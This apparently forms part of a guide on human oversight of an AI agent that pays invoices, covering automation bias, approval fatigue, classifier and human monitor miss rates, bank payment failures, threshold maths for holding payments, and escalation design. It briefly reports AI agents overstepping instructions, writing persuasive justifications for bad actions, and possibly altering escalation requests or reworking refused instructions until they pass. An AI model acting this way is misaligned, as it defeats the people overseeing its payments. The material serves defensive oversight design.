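At the invoice firm, the approvers are checking an agent. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare faults, and they lose skills they no longer practise. A clerk who has not matched an invoice by hand for two years is less able to notice when the agent has matched one wrongly. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a retrospective with the same title, credits Bainbridge's paper with a profound influence on later thinking about automation.

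People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, a tendency known as automation bias. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected and marked. The robot's marks were correct for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

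The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they spent on each image. Both uncovered nearly all of each image and reported trying hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, the firm cannot identify a careless approver by how long a payment stays open on screen.

The effect is large enough to matter for a pair of approvers. An approver who catches 4.2 of every five wrong payments misses about 15%, and one who catches 3.3 misses 34%. If both approvers' performance fell by that much, the share of wrong payments they both missed would rise from 2.4% to 11.6%, even if their misses were independent. The study was small, and its robot only pretended to inspect the boards. But the students had worked with the robot for only about an hour when it first failed, and approvers may trust an agent more after months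 of correct invoices.

### People approving an AI agent's actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and described the problem as approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove approval fatigue, because most of the requests are probably safe. If 99% of an agent's payments are correct, a perfect approver will approve 99% of them.

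Tests with planted errors give better evidence, because the researcher knows the right answer. Of the 1,053 paid testers described earlier, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Fatigue was only part of the problem, since testers let through roughly five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. If two reviewers each missed 86.4% of dangerous commands independently, both would miss the same command about 75% of the time.

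Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed, so both missed 110. Allowing for their different miss rates, the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's works out at about 0.09, which means the misses were close to independent. Yet adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second approver who rarely catches anything adds little, even if their misses are independent of the first's.

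The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no project or money of their own at risk. A treasury manager who sees five payments a day and is accountable for each should do better than 13.6%, but the study doesn't show how much better. Anthropic was also arguing for its own classifier, which it has since made the default for many users.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is less well controlled, because users chose which arrangement to use and the two groups may have been doing different work. The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%, often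 because it treated a vague request from the user as consent to a specific action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and the Friday invoice is closer to a high-stakes change than to a routine command.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent $894 million of loan principal to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, along with about $7.8 million in interest that it did intend to pay them. It had meant to move the principal into an internal account while it restructured the loans.

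Three people handled the payment under what Citibank called a "six-eye" procedure. According to BTW Media, the maker, the checker and the approver all believed that setting one field, labelled PRINCIPAL, would keep the principal inside the bank. The operating instructions required them to set three fields. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* explains that the screen encouraged the mistake by showing the principal going to an internal ledger account. But the Flexcube software sent every payment outside the bank unless staff overrode that default, according to Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*.

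The correlation between the three approvers was effectively 1 for this mistake, because they all held the same false belief about the software. They approved the payment without seeing what it would do. The final warning did not show the total or that principal would leave the bank. A line showing that about $902 million was going out, when staff expected $7.8 million, would have given them reason to question that belief.

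Staff discovered the error the next day. Some lenders kept the money, and the dispute over about $500 million did not end until Citibank settled with the last ten in December 2022 (Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020)).

### Citi's London trading error

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citi's London broker meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered the figure as the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

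The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a single pop-up then presented 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could override most of them together without reading them, and did. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* reports that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which no trader could override. Those blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. A second pop-up then displayed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

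Other controls suspended many of the orders, and the trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing them. By then the broker had sold $1.4 billion of shares. European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the mistake cost the firm $48 million.

Unlike the warning in the Revlon case, the confirmation screen at Citi's London desk showed the total. The trader accepted it anyway, after dismissing hundreds of other messages at once. No second person approved the order, and no warning stood out from the routine ones. The case also supports the argument for fixed limits, because the hard blocks worked when the warnings did not. The FCA found that Citi's main failing was having no hard limit on the size of a whole basket, a control its New York desk had had since 2013.

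An invoice approver can face the same design on a smaller scale. If the software lists a change of bank details 19th of 30 notices, below a missing cost code and an unusual date format, the approver may never see it.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to the Financial Times, which reported the error in February 2025, staff had used a rarely needed backup screen whose amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros. The employee who entered the payment did not delete the zeros, and a second employee assigned to check the entry missed them.

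About 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry a few hours later, and no money left the bank. Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped the money from leaving anyway.

The first two employees both checked the entry itself, without an independent source of information. The employee who found the error was looking at balances, where $81 trillion was hard to mistake for $280. The error was caught after posting and could be fixed then only because the entry was internal. A check 90 minutes after release would probably be too late for the Friday invoice.

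### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from several people, the kind of m-of-n rule described earlier.

Investigators found that the attackers had tampered with the web interface of Safe, whose software the signers used. The interface showed the signers a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. The transaction they actually signed replaced the code controlling the wallet, which let the attackers empty it. The signers confirmed the transaction on separate hardware devices, but these displayed it as technical data that a person could not easily interpret.

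The signatures were genuine and came from the right people, so they would have passed any check that only counted signatures. But the approval process did not reliably show signers what they were signing. They all relied on the same interface, so requiring one more signature through it would probably have produced another valid approval of the theft. A signer who had decoded the transaction with separate software, on a computer that did not load Safe's page, could have seen that it differed from the one displayed.

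### Giving approvers different information

The invoice firm can make its approvers' errors less correlated by giving them different evidence. The treasury manager might compare the invoice with the order and the delivery note, while her colleague checks the supplier's payment history and the log of changes to its bank details. In case the approval screen shows false details, one of them could read the account number from the instruction as the bank will receive it.

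The firm could also hide each approver's decision from the other until both have decided, though the evidence for this is mixed. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, pairs found about 70% of the targets in the last 80 images when neither inspector could see the other's marks, and about 67% when the second could see the first's. Hiding the decision removes one way for an approver to defer to the other, but it matters less than giving the approvers separate facts.

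There is a stronger reason to withhold the agent's explanation from approvers until they have read the documents. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary, since an agent could produce a persuasive justification for a bad action. When Anthropic included the commentary and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse at spotting overreach. People may react differently, but an approver who has just read that "the supplier confirmed its new account" has less reason to ask who confirmed it.

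### Calling the supplier

Calling a number that the firm held before the account change can reveal facts that the screen doesn't show. Of the 1,000 wrong payments in the earlier example, 155 looked normal on the screen. If all 155 were frauds involving a changed account, and calls exposed 80% of them, the two approvers would miss 56 wrong payments instead of 180. Adding a third approver who reads the same screen instead would catch only 21 more.

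The 80% figure is an assumption, and controlled trials of call-backs are hard to find. The main argument for call-backs is that the fraudster does not control the supplier's old number, which helps only if the firm makes the call itself. In 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used faked images and voices to impersonate colleagues. The fraudsters had arranged the call, so it gave the employee no independent evidence that the request was genuine.

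### Testing and reviewing the approvers

Airports insert false images of weapons into baggage scans, partly because people who rarely see a target become worse at finding one, which Cymek calls the low-prevalence effect. The fake invoices suggested earlier could counter this effect at the firm and show which steps approvers skip. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, only 60% of participants caught a mismatch between the patient's name on the wristband and in the electronic record. The median participant carried out one of the seven steps in the double-check.

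The same tests can measure the correlation between two approvers, if the firm shows each planted invoice to both of them even when one has already rejected it. Suppose the firm plants 100 altered invoices over a year. Each approver misses 30 and both miss 18. Rearranging the formula gives

r = (0.18 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.43

With only 100 tests, the estimate is rough. Even if the 30% miss rate were exact, the 95% range for the share of tests that both approvers miss would be about 12% to 27%, which puts r between roughly 0.1 and 0.8. A hundred tests are enough to detect a pair who nearly always miss the same payments, but not to rank pairs of managers. The firm should reveal each test soon after the decision, because approvers may otherwise assume that a real fraud is another test and reject it without telling anyone who could investigate.

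The FSB draft suggests investigating people who never refuse a payment, but a month without a refusal is little evidence that an approver is missing wrong payments. If one escalated payment in 100 is wrong, an approver who sees 100 in a month has a 37% chance of seeing no wrong payment. Over a year the approver sees 1,200, and the chance that all of them were correct is negligible, so someone who has refused none has almost certainly approved a wrong payment.

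A target for refusals would be a mistake, because approvers could meet it by refusing genuine payments. The FSB draft suggests rewarding the quality of oversight decisions instead. The firm could do this by giving each approver a private score for planted errors caught and genuine payments refused. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* gives direct experimental support for such individual feedback, because just expecting it was enough to make two people perform better than one.

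## Where to set the amount and risk at which a payment must wait

Every check takes time and delays a payment, so a check is worth making only if it is likely enough to stop a large enough loss. Published guidance leaves firms to work out that threshold for themselves. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* criticises the FSB's June draft because none of its case studies shows where an institution set its threshold or why. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, envisages escalating payments to a human according to risk level and amount, but leaves the thresholds to future work. A firm can calculate its thresholds from a few figures it knows or can estimate.

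### From Chow's rule to a rule for payments

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for declining and zero for a right answer. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being wrong, its expected penalty is p, so the system should decline whenever p is greater than c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no question. If c, the penalty for declining relative to a wrong answer, is 0.2, the system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and declines in between. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that c must be below 0.5, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

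For an invoice, declining means holding the payment for a person. Wrong payments differ in size, though, and people miss some of them, so the rule needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the payment is wrong
- A, the amount at stake
- u, the share of that amount the firm could not recover
- d, the chance that the reviewer catches the error
- c, the cost of review and delay

If the firm releases the payment at once, its expected loss is p × A × u. If it holds the payment, it spends c and still expects to lose p × A × u × (1 − d), because the reviewer misses some errors. Holding is cheaper when

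p × A × u × d > c

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. If the reviewer never catches anything, d is 0 and no payment is worth holding, however large.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost c that varies from case to case. This suits invoices, because holding one that is due in two weeks costs little more than the reviewer's time, while holding one that must be paid before a cargo can leave port may cost thousands of euros.

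### Thresholds for the invoice firm

Suppose the firm can't recover 60% of the money it pays wrongly (u = 0.6) and a reviewer catches 70% of errors (d = 0.7). A review costs €15, made up of ten minutes of a manager's time at €60 an hour and €5 for the delay. These values are illustrative. Rearranging the rule gives the amount above which a payment should wait:

A = c / (p × u × d)

If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the threshold is 15 / (0.001 × 0.6 × 0.7), or about €35,700. If the supplier's bank details have just changed and the chance of an error is 2%, the threshold falls to about €1,800.

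The same calculation shows when a second approver is worth the cost. The first approver misses 30% of errors. If the second catches only 40% of those, because the two tend to miss the same things, the second stops 12% of all wrong payments. At another €15 per check, a second approver is worth the cost for payments above 15 / (0.001 × 0.6 × 0.12), or about €208,000.

| Kind of payment | Assumed p | One approver pays above | A second approver pays above |
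|---|---|---|---|
| Established supplier, nothing unusual | 0.1% | €35,700 | €208,000 |
| Unusual timing | 0.3% | €11,900 | €69,400 |
| New payee | 1% | €3,600 | €20,800 |
| Changed bank details | 2% | €1,800 | €10,400 |

For the Friday invoice, the first approver prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × €480,000 × 0.6 × 0.7, or €4,032, and the second prevents a further €691. Both are well worth €15. The first figure also limits the cost of delay the firm should accept. If waiting until Monday would breach a contract and cost €5,000, the firm should pay on Friday under the rule unless it can improve the check. If calling the supplier raised d from 0.7 to 0.9, the expected saving would rise to €5,184, enough to justify the hold.

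The firm's limit of €100,000 looks too high on these figures. It would be right for established suppliers only if about one payment in 2,800 were wrong. It is far too high for changed accounts. If the firm pays 50 invoices a month to changed accounts, averaging €20,000 each, nearly all of them will be paid without review. Reviewing them would cost €750 and prevent an expected loss of €8,400.

It is better to estimate u from data than to guess it. Brazil publishes recovery figures for Pix, its instant payment system, and *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) uses them to simulate Pix fraud. In 2025 the central bank's recovery mechanism returned 9% of the money in the claims that banks accepted. That would put u at 0.91 and lower the threshold for an established supplier from €35,700 to about €23,500. The true u is somewhat lower, because banks also recover some money by freezing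 suspicious credits, and the 9% excludes that money.

The cost c should also include the cost of genuine payments that reviewers refuse by mistake. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the genuine payments they review. If each mistake cost the invoice firm €200 to correct, these mistakes would add an average of €6 to the cost of a review and raise the threshold from €35,700 to €50,000.

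The rule minimises the average loss, which is reasonable for a firm that can absorb an occasional large loss. A firm with €300,000 in the bank can't treat a small chance of losing €480,000 like a small fee. It needs a limit above which every payment waits, whatever the estimated p, as in the bounded action authority described earlier.

### How evidence moves the threshold

A longer clean record lowers the highest plausible value of p and so raises the threshold. If the firm uses the 3/n bound for p, the threshold becomes c × n / (3 × u × d), which rises by about €12 with each correct payment.

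| Comparable payments, all correct | p used in the rule | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | €3,600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | €35,700 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | €357,000 |

To release a €480,000 invoice from an established supplier without review, the firm would first need about 40,000 comparable payments with no errors. At 100 large payments a month, that would take over 33 years. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes the aim of bounded autonomy as expanding the actions that agents can safely perform, but a clean record alone would take too long to build to justify including invoices this large.

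The firm seldom needs to know p exactly. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes, all that matters is whether p is above or below the threshold. Holding the Friday invoice is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about one in 13,400, so a manager who thinks the chance is 1% and one who thinks it is 5% should both hold the invoice.

A precise estimate of p matters for payments near the threshold. Suppose the firm changed 600 supplier accounts last year and 12 of the payments that followed were fraudulent. The estimate of p is then 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.5%, so the threshold could be anywhere from about €1,000 to €3,600.

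Underestimating p can also cost the firm more than overestimating it, which wastes at most €15 on each payment held unnecessarily. The loss from an underestimate grows with the amount of the payment. If the firm estimated p at 0.005% instead of 2% for the Friday invoice, the threshold would rise to about €714,000, and the firm would forgo a review worth €4,032 to save €15. It should therefore prefer a high estimate while it has reviewers to spare.

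Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that his rule is inappropriate when a system must estimate them from data. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors, and that they proposed a separate threshold for each class. The firm can similarly keep separate error counts and thresholds for established suppliers, new payees and changed accounts, so that a mistake in one estimate doesn't affect the others.

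### Why a single fixed amount fails

With a fixed limit of €35,700, a fraudster could send 14 invoices of about €34,300 instead of one for €480,000. At a p of 0.1%, reviewing any one of them would save €14.40 on average, just under the €15 cost of the review, so the firm would release all 14. But all 14 invoices use the same account, so a single call to check it would prevent an expected loss of about €202.

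Small errors can also add up without anyone trying to hide them. When the amount at stake is below c / (u × d), or about €36 here, a review isn't worth €15 even if the payment is certain to be wrong. Suppose a supplier's template leads the agent to add a €30 delivery charge twice. The rule would never hold an invoice for that charge alone, but over 2,000 invoices the firm would overpay €60,000. A person who found the cause while reviewing one invoice would prevent the overpayments on later ones.

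A fixed amount also doesn't account for how much the firm could recover. If u is only 0.05 for duplicate payments to long-standing suppliers and p is 0.1%, a review is worthwhile only above about €429,000. The same limit would be dangerous for a payment to a new account.

People also change their behaviour when they know the limit. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Ján Palguta and Filip Pertold studied Czech public procurement, where officials had more freedom to choose bidders for contracts below certain values. Contracts bunched just below those thresholds, and these were more likely to go to companies with anonymous owners. The officials estimated the contract values themselves, so they could stay under a threshold more easily than an outside supplier can stay under an invoice limit. But a firm's own staff usually know the limit, and suppliers may work it out from which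 invoices get paid quickly.

If dishonest invoices bunch just below the €35,700 threshold and raise p there from 0.1% to 0.5%, the estimate used to set the threshold is wrong for those invoices, and the right threshold for them is about €7,100. The firm can look for bunching by comparing the number of invoices slightly below the threshold with the number slightly above it. Round prices such as €35,000 can produce a similar pattern, so the firm should make the same comparison for the months before it introduced the threshold. Holding a random share of smaller payments would also make it riskier to submit dishonest invoices just below the threshold.

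### Running totals and triggers

To counter splitting, the firm should add up payments that could be wrong for the same reason. All 14 invoices depend on one account number, so the threshold should apply to the total the firm has paid to that account since someone last confirmed the number. The expected loss grows with each invoice, but the firm needs only one call to confirm the number.

This rule won't interrupt the firm too often. A supplier that sends a €10,000 invoice every month would pass the €35,700 limit with its fourth invoice, so someone would confirm its account about three times a year. The firm has to total payments by account number as well as by supplier name, or several invented suppliers could share one account and each stay under the limit. This limit and the others in the table are illustrative.

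| Running total | Period | Illustrative limit | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to one account number | Since someone last confirmed the account | The threshold for that kind of payee | One large invoice split into several |
| Payments to one supplier | 30 days | 25% above the supplier's usual month | Duplicates and gradual overcharging |
| Payments to all new payees | 7 days | €20,000 | Several invented suppliers, each paid a little |
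| Differences of one type between invoice and order | 90 days | €500 | A small mistake that keeps recurring |

A trigger such as a new payee raises p, which lowers the amount at which the payment must wait. Unusual timing can also be a trigger. Zeimarani and colleagues note that Brazil caps individuals' Pix transfers at R$1,000 from 8 pm to 6 am, though customers can raise the cap. An invoice firm might treat a payment as unusual if it arrives outside working hours, comes well before its due date or is the second to the same supplier that week.

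When two triggers apply, the firm can combine them by multiplying odds. In the earlier table, unusual timing triples the odds of an error, and changed bank details raise them about twentyfold. Together they multiply the starting odds of about 1 in 1,000 by roughly 61, which gives a p of about 5.8% and a threshold of about €620. Multiplying is correct only if the triggers are independent among genuine payments and among wrong ones. If suppliers that change banks also tend to send urgent invoices, it exaggerates the risk. Counting errors among payments with both triggers would then be better, though the firm may have too few such payments for a reliable estimate.

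### When reviewers run out of time

So far c has been a fixed €15, but when the reviewer is busy, examining one payment also makes others wait. Suppose the rule selects 12 payments a day and the treasury manager can examine only five. She should take the five with the highest p × A × u × d. If the fifth would save €60 on average, any payment that takes its place has to save at least €60, so the effective cost of a review is €60. This raises the threshold for an established supplier from €35,700 to about €143,000.

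The firm can also use that figure to tell when it needs more reviewers. If reviewing the next payment in the queue would save €55 and extra staff could do it for €15, the firm loses money by leaving it unchecked. The savings per review fall as the firm adds reviewers. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same pattern in Chow's work, where each additional case a system declines reduces errors by less.

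Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the length of the expert's queue in the rule for deferring. Each time a language model answers a question, software decides whether to accept the answer or send it to an expert. The penalty for sending it includes the expert's time and the extra waiting it causes for later questions. This penalty rises as the queue lengthens, so the software accepts less reliable answers when the queue is long. In their tests, accounting for the queue gave no benefit when the expert dealt with each question before the next arrived, but it greatly reduced the overall penalty when questions piled up. They assume that the experts are always right, which is not true of the treasury manager.

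PixSim models analysts who make mistakes. It assumes they catch between 50% and 85% of the frauds they review, depending on the type. A payment can wait up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and then it goes through even if nobody has reviewed it. Zeimarani and colleagues compared two rules for deciding which payments analysts review. The fixed rule sends payments above one fraud score to analysts and blocks those above a higher score. The queue-aware rule sends analysts fewer payments when their queue is long.

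| Analysts | Fraud value lost, fixed rule | Fraud value lost, queue-aware rule | Alerts that expired, fixed rule | Alerts that expired, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 22% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 31% | 77% | 12% |

With no intervention, victims lost 78.5% of the money. The fixed rule did better than the queue-aware rule with six analysts but had no advantage with three, when most of its alerts expired. A test with four analysts suggested that the queue-aware rule might do better, but ten new simulations did not confirm this. Only the fixed rule could block a payment without a review, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of taking the queue into account.

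Analysts' schedules also made a large difference. When their hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. Scheduling the same total hours to match when payments arrived reduced that to 2%. The invoice firm could likewise gain more from having its deputy work late on Fridays than from adjusting the threshold.

Poor fraud scores did more damage than a small review team did. Zeimarani and colleagues added noise to the scores until a fraudulent payment scored higher than a genuine one only about 70% of the time. Many genuine payments then received the highest possible score, and the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 of them. They estimated that fraud and wrongful blocks together cost 7.8 times the money at risk from fraud, so approving every payment would have cost less. A firm with an unreliable estimate of p should therefore use it to send payments for review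 before using it to refuse them.

### Learning when to defer

A firm could train software to choose both which payments to review and who should review them, an approach researchers call learning to defer. Chow's rule depends only on how likely the machine is to be wrong, whereas this software also estimates how likely a particular person is to be right. The holding rule would then need a separate estimate of d for each reviewer and kind of payment.

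Early methods for deciding which cases to send to a human assumed one expert with unlimited time. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) is a fraud benchmark with more realistic limits, containing a million synthetic applications to open bank accounts and the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. Each analyst can handle only a set number of cases per batch, and in some scenarios half the team is absent. The benchmark doesn't include payments, and no real analyst took part.

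In its main results, the simplest method did best. It rejected the applications with the highest fraud scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until they had no capacity left, and accepted the rest. Its errors cost 16% to 19% less than when the model decided everything. Two methods that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes did worse, possibly because the training data contained too few frauds to learn which analysts miss them. One of these methods did better than random assignment when the analysts followed simpler patterns.

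Alves, Leitão and colleagues had more success with the follow-up, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). They trained their system on one analyst's decision per case, which is all most firms record. The system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right, then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within each analyst's workload limit. With teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

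An invoice firm with 12 frauds a year could not reliably learn which manager catches which kind of fraud. Planting test invoices would give it more data, but with two or three approvers it may gain little from a complex system for deciding who checks each invoice. It may get most of the benefit from a simple rule, such as sending foreign tax invoices to the person who understands them.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes how a firm can tell whether its estimates are still valid. Deng separates a fraud score from permission to act on it. The firm checks a random sample of payments, including some that software would otherwise approve alone, and waits until it knows which were fraudulent. It then calculates an upper bound on the error rate and adds an allowance that grows with the age of the evidence. Software may approve a group of payments only if the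 bound plus the allowance is below the firm's limit; otherwise, people keep deciding on that group.

The allowance is necessary because past results alone can't prove anything about today's payments. Deng shows that the same past data could fit a current error rate of zero or 100% unless the firm assumes a limit on how fast the rate can change. The firm has to choose that limit, and the guarantee fails if fraudsters change their methods fast enough to push the error rate past it.

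Checking a sample also takes reviewers' time. In one of Deng's tests, with no allowance for change, software handled 84.4% of cases but people still reviewed 24.1%, which implies that people checked about 8.5% of cases that the software would have handled alone. Checking too few cases delayed automation, and checking too many eventually increased the total workload. Deng simulated the checks on existing fraud data, so the percentages are not a forecast for an invoice firm.

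Deng also measures errors by number and by value, and the two rates can differ widely. If the firm makes 999 correct payments of €500 and one wrong payment of €480,000, its error rate is 0.1% by number and 49% by value. A p based on all payments is therefore safe to use in the holding rule only if large payments go wrong no more often than small ones.

### Whether a model's confidence can serve as p

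An agent could also supply p by reporting how sure it is that a payment is correct. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning payments it rates at 99% are right 99% of the time. Even a model that is usually right can be uncalibrated.

Saketos and colleagues tested a common measure of confidence on small Qwen language models. They generated 20 answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the most common one. This agreement score was a useful guide to accuracy on school mathematics problems, where the smallest model in their main tests was close to calibrated. It was nearly useless on medical exam questions. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

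If the invoice agent behaved like the larger model on medical questions, complete agreement would suggest a p of zero and the firm would never hold the payment. The true p would be 21%, so the firm should hold any payment above about €170. Saketos and colleagues measured each method's avoidable cost by comparing it with an ideal rule that knew the true accuracy. On the medical questions, a rule that treated the agreement score as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of their best method. On mathematics, where the score was informative, the same rule was competitive.

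Larger models may do better, but their confidence needs testing too. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence on exam questions closely matched its accuracy before the final stages of training, but less closely afterwards. Neither result covers invoices, and current models may differ from both.

Payments also need much finer estimates than exam questions, because raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% moves the threshold from €35,700 to €357,000. With 20 answers, the agreement score moves in steps of 5%, so the lowest estimate of p above zero is 5%. To express a p of 0.1%, the agent would have to generate at least 1,000 answers for each invoice. To confirm that estimate, the firm would need about 3,000 checked payments at that level, all correct.

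Better calibration on ordinary invoices would not solve the problem of fraud. All 20 answers may agree on the new account number in the forged email because the agent has read the email correctly, but their agreement doesn't show who sent it.

The firm can still use the agent's reported confidence to sort payments into groups, then estimate p from the errors counted in each group instead of from the percentage the agent reported. But the firm mainly finds out whether a payment was correct by reviewing it. If the first three payments in a group are correct, a plain average puts p at zero. The firm then stops reviewing that group and gets no further evidence that could correct the estimate.

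Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy that starts low and rises as experts check more answers. For the invoice firm, three correct payments would show only that p is at most 63%, with 95% confidence, so the firm would keep reviewing nearly everything in the group. The researchers' best method used a less cautious version of this estimate, which suggests that a firm can also waste money by being too pessimistic for too long.

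Until a group has enough checked payments, the firm should let an agent's low confidence cause a hold but not let its high confidence prevent one. An agent that is unsure about a €900 invoice may have found a real problem, and a needless hold costs €15. Even if the agent is 99.9% sure about the Friday invoice, the firm should keep the 2% estimate that comes from the new account number.

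## Whether an escalation reaches a person who can act

The rule for holding payments depends on somebody reviewing each held payment. On the earlier figures, reviewing the Friday invoice prevents an expected loss of €4,032. If the software releases payments when nobody responds, and only half of Friday-evening requests get a response, the expected saving falls to €2,016. The firm therefore has to decide before the agent starts work who will respond, by when, and what happens to the payment if nobody does.

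### Fixing the escalation target in advance

An agent that looked for a suitable person at 17:40 on a Friday might choose the manager who usually approves fastest, or a contact named in the fraudster's email. Even if it found the right person, she might have no login, or the bank might not accept her instructions. The firm should choose the contact and arrange her login and bank authorisation when it grants the agent its authority, because it can't do so in the few minutes before the bank's cut-off.

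| What to fix | At the invoice firm | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | The treasury manager | Everyone who reads a shared mailbox assumes a colleague has replied |
| Named deputies | Two, in a set order | The treasury manager is on a plane |
| Hours of cover | Whenever the agent can release payments, including holidays | A payment comes due when nobody is on duty |
| Power to stop the payment | She can keep the hold without permission and can instruct the bank | She spots the fraud but has to find someone who can act |
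| No stake in the payment | Nobody who ordered the goods, changed the bank details or earns a bonus for prompt payment | The person deciding wants the money to go out |
| A separate channel | The gateway sends the request to her phone | The agent, or an intruder controlling it, alters, delays or answers the request |
| A deadline | 15 minutes to acknowledge the request | The request waits for one person while a deputy is free |
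| A default | Keep holding | Silence counts as approval |

If each of the three people is reachable 90% of the time and their absences are unrelated, at least one will be reachable 99.9% of the time. But a public holiday or an office party can make all three unreachable at once. The firm could name a deputy in another country, or stop the agent from releasing payments when there aren't enough people to staff the rota.

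### Refusing, holding or releasing on silence

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance for its cloud customers, warns that agents can stall indefinitely if an approval process has no time limit. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. The firm has to work out which default is safe for a payment.

| If nobody answers | Effect on a genuine invoice | Effect on a fraudulent invoice | Main weakness |
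|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The supplier waits, and someone has to prepare a new payment | The money stays | The sender can correct the instruction and try again |
| Keep holding | The supplier waits | The money stays | Held payments pile up and people forget them |
| Release | The supplier gets paid on time | The thief gets €480,000 | A fraudster can pick a time when nobody is on duty |

Holding the Friday invoice until Monday would cost about €395 in interest at an illustrative 10% a year, much less than the €4,032 it saves. Releasing a payment when nobody answers makes sense only for small payments to unchanged accounts, where the agent has asked about something minor such as a missing cost code. Even then, a fraudster who learns of the rule can time a payment for a holiday weekend. Short staffing can also let payments through, as it did in the PixSim simulation when most of one rule's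 alerts expired.

Refusal suits a clearly defective instruction, provided a person sees the refusal. If only the agent sees it, the agent may change the instruction until it passes. In most other cases, the better default is to keep holding the payment, as long as each hold has an owner and a time for the next review. Banks also face legal limits on how long they can hold a customer's payment, but here the firm is holding its own payment.

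### The Friday invoice from hold to decision

Suppose the firm's bank accepts payments until 18:30 on Fridays. The firm could write its procedure in the form below, which uses invented times.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 17:40 | The gateway holds the payment and alerts the treasury manager through an app and an automated phone call |
| 17:55 | She has not responded, so the gateway alerts her first deputy |
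| 18:01 | The deputy acknowledges the request and opens the invoice, the old and new account numbers and Wednesday's email |
| 18:08 | He calls the supplier's old number and finds the office closed |
| 18:12 | He steps the decision up to the finance director, because he can't tell what a late payment would cost |
| 18:20 | She finds that the contract provides only for interest, keeps the hold and sets a review for Monday morning |
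| 18:30 | The bank's cut-off passes |
| Monday 09:00 | The gateway reminds the treasury manager |
| 09:10 | She calls the old number and asks whether the supplier has changed banks |

If the supplier has not changed banks, the treasury manager rejects the payment, restores the old account number and has the firm investigate the email. The agent can then prepare a new payment to the old account, but the new payment needs its own approvals. If the change is genuine, she signs, and a colleague who took no part in changing the bank details checks the payment separately and signs too. The gateway then re-screens the payment and releases it.

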